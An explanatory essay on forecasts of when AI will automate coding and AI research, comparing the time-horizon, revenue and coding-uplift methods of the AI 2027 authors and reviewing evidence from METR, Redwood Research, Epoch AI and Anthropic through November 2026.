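| Time horizon | Month-long projects that change up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in much larger codebases, with files totalling about 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code has to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
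| Specialization | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | All of this with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters had reasonable data only for time horizons and for cost and speed. For the time horizon gap, Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that an AI that saturates RE-Bench could do tasks that take about two and a half hours with 80% reliability, and that it would need to reach about 90 hours. That requires roughly five doublings, at about three months each. They compare the AI with top experts, so these hours are more demanding than METR's. For cost and speed, Lifland used the falling price of running AI, but later found a mistake in his reasoning. Correcting it would have raised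 his estimate from 6.9 months to 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data.

The sums in the last row are lower than the model's median totals because each gap has a small chance of being very long, and one long gap is enough to make the total large. Suppose two independent gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. Each has a median of 3, so the medians add up to 6, but the median of the total is 10. The simulation assumes the gaps tend to be long or short together, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. The sums also aren't calendar months, because in the model AI speeds up research along the way.

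Most of the other estimates, including the one for the feedback gap, are judgment calls. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score at any time, and AIs did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Real projects seldom allow that. Lifland guessed that losing the repeated attempts would set AI back by 1 to 18 months, and that this change covered 5–50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate. He also guessed that an AI would already have covered 50–90% of the distance by passing the earlier milestones. OpenAI's o3-mini combined these guesses into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6, and Lifland thought the result seemed roughly right.

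A similar calculation by Jurkovic gives 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic also found that AI's results on METR's messier tasks were 7 to 15 months behind its results on the cleaner ones, but still chose a final median of only 3 months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work. FutureSearch's forecasters settled on 18.3 months. They argued that without a score to consult, an AI would have to work out what dozens of people in the company want while those people's priorities kept changing. The 15-month difference between the two estimates for this gap is almost half of Jurkovic's total.

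FutureSearch gives the same explanation, word for word, for the 14.7 months of "other" gaps as for the feedback gap. Unless this is a copying error, FutureSearch may have counted some of the same difficulty twice.

With these inputs, Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028. His May 2025 revision moved it to March 2030. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research made the largest difference, adding eight months. New assumptions about the growth of research staff added four months, and those about computing power added two. The superexponential curve that caused so many problems in the time horizon model has less influence here because the horizon doesn't have to grow as far.

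titotal had less to say about the gaps than about the curve, but pointed out that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so there is no good way to validate them. Lifland and Jurkovic had at least tied each gap to a milestone that someone could test later, and they thought it plausible that people would build the benchmarks to do so.

### Whether passing tests means usable code

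Another critic objected that forecasters have a poor record of listing what a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Lifland replied that for most earlier benchmarks, it was clearer in advance that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding. But he accepted the warning and cited chess, which people once thought would require general intelligence. The model allows for unforeseen gaps only in its "other" row, for which Lifland's median is less than six months.

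In explaining his feedback estimate, Lifland wrote that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while its real-world impact was "less than I would have expected". In 2025 some forecasts missed in the opposite direction. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported having been somewhat too optimistic about that year's benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI revenue. The AI 2027 scenario was also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AIs fix real problems in open-source software. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%. Revenue comes from far more than engineering, though, so Cotra's result is weak evidence of how well AI does an engineer's job.

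METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and METR adjusted the AI results to account for this. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

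Each AI had one attempt and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not claim to have found a limit on what AIs can do. The human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so the study covers much smaller jobs than any of the forecasting model's milestones. Maintainer approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this evidence is weak, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the AIs that were the best available at release. The study therefore supports including a gap between passing tests and writing usable code, but doesn't show how many months it takes to close.

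Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR checked 27 of its problems for this and found it in one.

AI's results on RE-Bench have improved quickly, but in 2025 they improved less than AI 2027 authors Kokotajlo and Larsen had expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the two placed 41st and 16th among 413 forecasters for their 2025 predictions, but both did worst on the RE-Bench question. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table compiled from METR's logs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a success rate of 3% across all seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 62% later that year, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in early 2026.

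Success in these logs means matching the average score of human experts who had eight hours. That score is far below 1.5, so the 97% doesn't show that RE-Bench is saturated in the supplement's sense, though it is reasonably consistent with the curve's date of 2026.

AIs of the same generation were already doing much longer projects than RE-Bench contains when they could check their own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two software projects on which AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work with little supervision. The AIs wrote their own tests and kept improving the code until it passed, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

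Later results show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AIs rebuild existing programs. Some of these programs are tens of thousands of lines long, about the size of project in the forecasting model's first milestone. The reliability is still short of 80%, and the AI has an unusually clear specification because it is copying a working program. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents inside AI companies complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker when a task needs strategic judgment.

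In Redwood Research's figures, AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's. The horizon on the easily checked tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times the horizon on the internal ones, or between five and six doublings. If the internal horizon doubled every 3.5 months, METR's figure for 2024 onward, it would take roughly 19 to 21 months to reach the horizon on the easily checked tasks.

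The closest equivalent in the model is the sum of the gaps for engineering complexity, feedback, parallel projects and specialization. Lifland's medians for these gaps add up to about 12 months, Jurkovic's to 8 and FutureSearch's to 34. The new estimate is between Lifland's and FutureSearch's, but it is very uncertain. It uses a factor of 20, while Redwood Research considers a factor well above 100 plausible. A factor of 100 would raise the estimate to between 27 and 29 months.

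## How revenue and measured coding speed-ups entered the forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 models contained one economic assumption. From 2029 they halved the growth rate of computing power, because companies can't keep multiplying their investment in chips and data centers. Since half of AI progress in the models comes from computing power, this slowed progress by a quarter, before counting any help from AI itself. The slowdown could delay a superhuman coder only in simulations that hadn't reached one before 2029. The models didn't use economic data to estimate how close that milestone was.

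### Revenue as a side check

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one, the AI Futures Model. It simulates how the growth of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) depends on chips, research staff and AI's own contribution to research. To estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, the project still extended METR's time horizon trend to a guessed target.

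The announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also includes a very simple revenue forecast. The leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. The authors extended this trend to $100 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year. That 5,000-fold increase would take about six years, until around the end of 2031.

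They gave this date some weight in their overall judgment but kept it out of the model for three reasons. Every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off, although they thought AI might be the exception because in principle it can do everything. Revenue trends also change all the time, and they wanted to forecast the causes of those changes. They also didn't know what level of revenue counts as AGI. If it were $1 trillion instead of $100 trillion, the same calculation would end in late 2028.

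They were soon proved right about changing trends. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in 2026 up to the time of writing. At 8 times a year, $20 billion would grow to $100 trillion in about four years instead of six. Some of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue had been growing 10 times a year and OpenAI's 3 to 4 times. That shift speeds up total growth even if neither company grows faster than before.

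The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The authors attributed this mainly to modeling better how AI speeds up research, and much less to new evidence. Lifland's model median was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

By April 2026 much of that delay had disappeared. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and shifted Lifland's by a similar amount. They noted that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", and cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But they still considered METR's trend "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI would automate coding. They mostly revised their estimates of that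 trend, with Kokotajlo shortening the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one. He did so because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him when he used it, not because of any new measurement of the horizon required. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

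### From a twofold speed-up to a twentyfold one

In August the AI 2027 authors named two "huge weaknesses" of the time horizon method. They didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and they disagreed strongly with other people about how superexponential the trend should be. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two other ways of estimating the effective compute an automated coder needs. One uses revenue, and the other, which the authors prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

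An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extend is the added speed, uplift minus 1. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and D the doubling time of the added speed, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D. The added speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, this puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

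The target matters much less here than it does for time horizons. The full model puts the uplift at 32 in the median case, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months. What matters more is how much AI helps now and how fast that help is growing. Keeping the target at 20, these are the arrival dates for some other values:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Added speed doubles every 3.5 months | Added speed doubles every 5 months |
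|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

Each of these numbers has appeared somewhere in the evidence, and the dates span three years.

In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the added speed doubles more quickly as that share approaches 100%. The authors set the curve's ceiling above 100% because they consider it unrealistic that people would always do some coding better, as a ceiling of exactly 100% would imply. The model also includes the extra research speed that AI provides along the way, so it can give an earlier date than the simple formula.

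### How much AI speeds up programmers

The low values in the table come from an experiment by METR (2026). In it, 57 experienced open-source developers listed more than 800 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Ten of the developers had taken part in METR's earlier study, which covered February to June 2025 and found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the new study, which began in August 2025, those ten took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, and both intervals include no effect.

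METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours instead of 20. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to record how long each task took. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. This is reasonable, and the participants were also using 2025 tools outside the AI companies. But because the experiment failed, the forecast lacks a good measurement of its most important input.

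The 4 is the geometric mean of employees' speed-up estimates in an April 2026 Anthropic survey about Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model. Anthropic's surveys had given 1.25 seven months earlier, so the added speed had grown 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. Because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-run capability trend, the authors estimated when a model that good would have come out if the company had stayed on trend, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

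There are good reasons to distrust the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it, and urged Anthropic to say so if it didn't think the survey meant much. METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk. It cited the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and the fact that people are bad at estimating their own speed-up. In Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated gains ranging from 30% to 700%.

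Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably exaggerate the added speed, but argues that if they always overstate it by the same factor, their estimates still give the right doubling time. However, that factor might easily grow when a company has just built a model that its staff find exciting. He settled on a doubling time of 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, whose subjective sense was that the doubling time was longer.

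A broader survey supports a slower trend. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The past figures imply that the added value doubled in about seven months, while the forecast implies that the next doubling will take about 20 months. The survey measured value rather than coding speed, and METR suspects the highest answers were overstated. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered an earlier gap between perceived and actual gains.

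Evidence from output points the other way. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He had to assume that the code was no wordier and that each line was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole, which presumably implies a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a sensible compromise between all these figures.

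### Revenue as a function of capability

The revenue method in the August model is more careful than the December calculation. It ties the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks into one number. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. If R₀ is revenue at a score of E₀, then at a score of E it is

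R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

The authors then guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an automated coder, and find the capability level that corresponds to that revenue. Because revenue depends on capability and not directly on the date, a slowdown in data center construction makes the forecast date later, and AI's help with research makes it earlier.

The index was at 161 in August and rising by 15 points a year, so the formula implies tenfold revenue growth a year, the rate Anthropic had achieved for several years. The authors didn't believe this would last. Their median estimate of the current growth rate is fivefold to sevenfold a year. They adjusted by intuition for other influences on revenue that the formula leaves out, such as the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and the profit it makes on each answer.

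The weakest part of the revenue method is its guess about the target. If revenue grows 5 to 7 times a year, a tenfold error in the target moves the forecast date by 14 to 17 months. Doubling or halving the target in the uplift method moves the date by about five months. This is one reason the authors give the most weight to uplift, which has the clearest target of the three measures. They also expect uplift to grow more nearly exponentially with effective compute than the time horizon does. However, current uplift is the least reliably measured of the three. The authors acknowledge that time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

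The new approach is also closer to the 2025 one than it looks, because revenue enters the forecast through an index of benchmark scores. The authors also used Anthropic's trend on that index to correct the doubling time of uplift.

### Three methods and three forecasters

Kokotajlo was "struck by the fact" that all three methods gave him basically the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The authors acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. They tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.

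The agreement is weak evidence. Each method has at least one input that nobody can observe yet, and one person with a settled view of the date chose all of them. The methods also share the same simulation of computing power, research staff and automation, so a mistake there affects all three dates. A better test is whether different people get the same answer from the same evidence. These were the authors' overall forecasts for the automated coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

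| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Adding revenue and measured coding speed-ups gave the authors more ways to estimate a date but did not bring their forecasts much closer together. Their medians are more than two years apart.

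### How AI 2027's own numbers did

Kokotajlo also used the scenario as a forecast. The authors compared its predictions with what had happened and found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

In the group's earlier grading of its 2025 predictions, overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, but individual measures varied widely. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction, while the speed-up of AI research was at only 17%, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Their worst error was on public attention to AI, where the survey they had chosen showed no progress. They also saw no sign of China merging its AI projects, which the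 scenario has happening by mid-2026. The scenario was nearly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, since the gap was about four months on the capabilities index.

Actual revenue then overtook the $35 billion that OpenBrain earns in the scenario's 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, so the larger of them had at least $50 billion. Annualized revenue is higher than what a company growing this fast has earned over the past year, but the gap between $50 billion and $35 billion is still considerable. The scenario had been too optimistic, however, about SWE-bench Verified.

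Other forecasters underestimated both revenue and benchmark scores. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had expected the two companies to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure at least five months early. Todd was more bullish than most and had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. The best models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This record doesn't favor extrapolating revenue over benchmarks, because most forecasts of both were too low.

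### November 2026

The August forecast lasted less than three months. In early November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, its computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

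Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of AI 2027. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three versions, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The result was a large surprise for him even though his three methods had agreed.

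A 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress is a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. Barring a deliberate slowdown, all the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers, in 2027. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Extending employees' own reports of their speed-up gave mid-2028, the latest date of any method they tried.

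Cotra (2026) reached a similar view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much.

METR's estimate rests largely on benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compares progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled since. According to Lorica, the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If 1.4 is more accurate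 and AI still accounts for 80% of it, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and the August model was much less wrong than its authors concluded.
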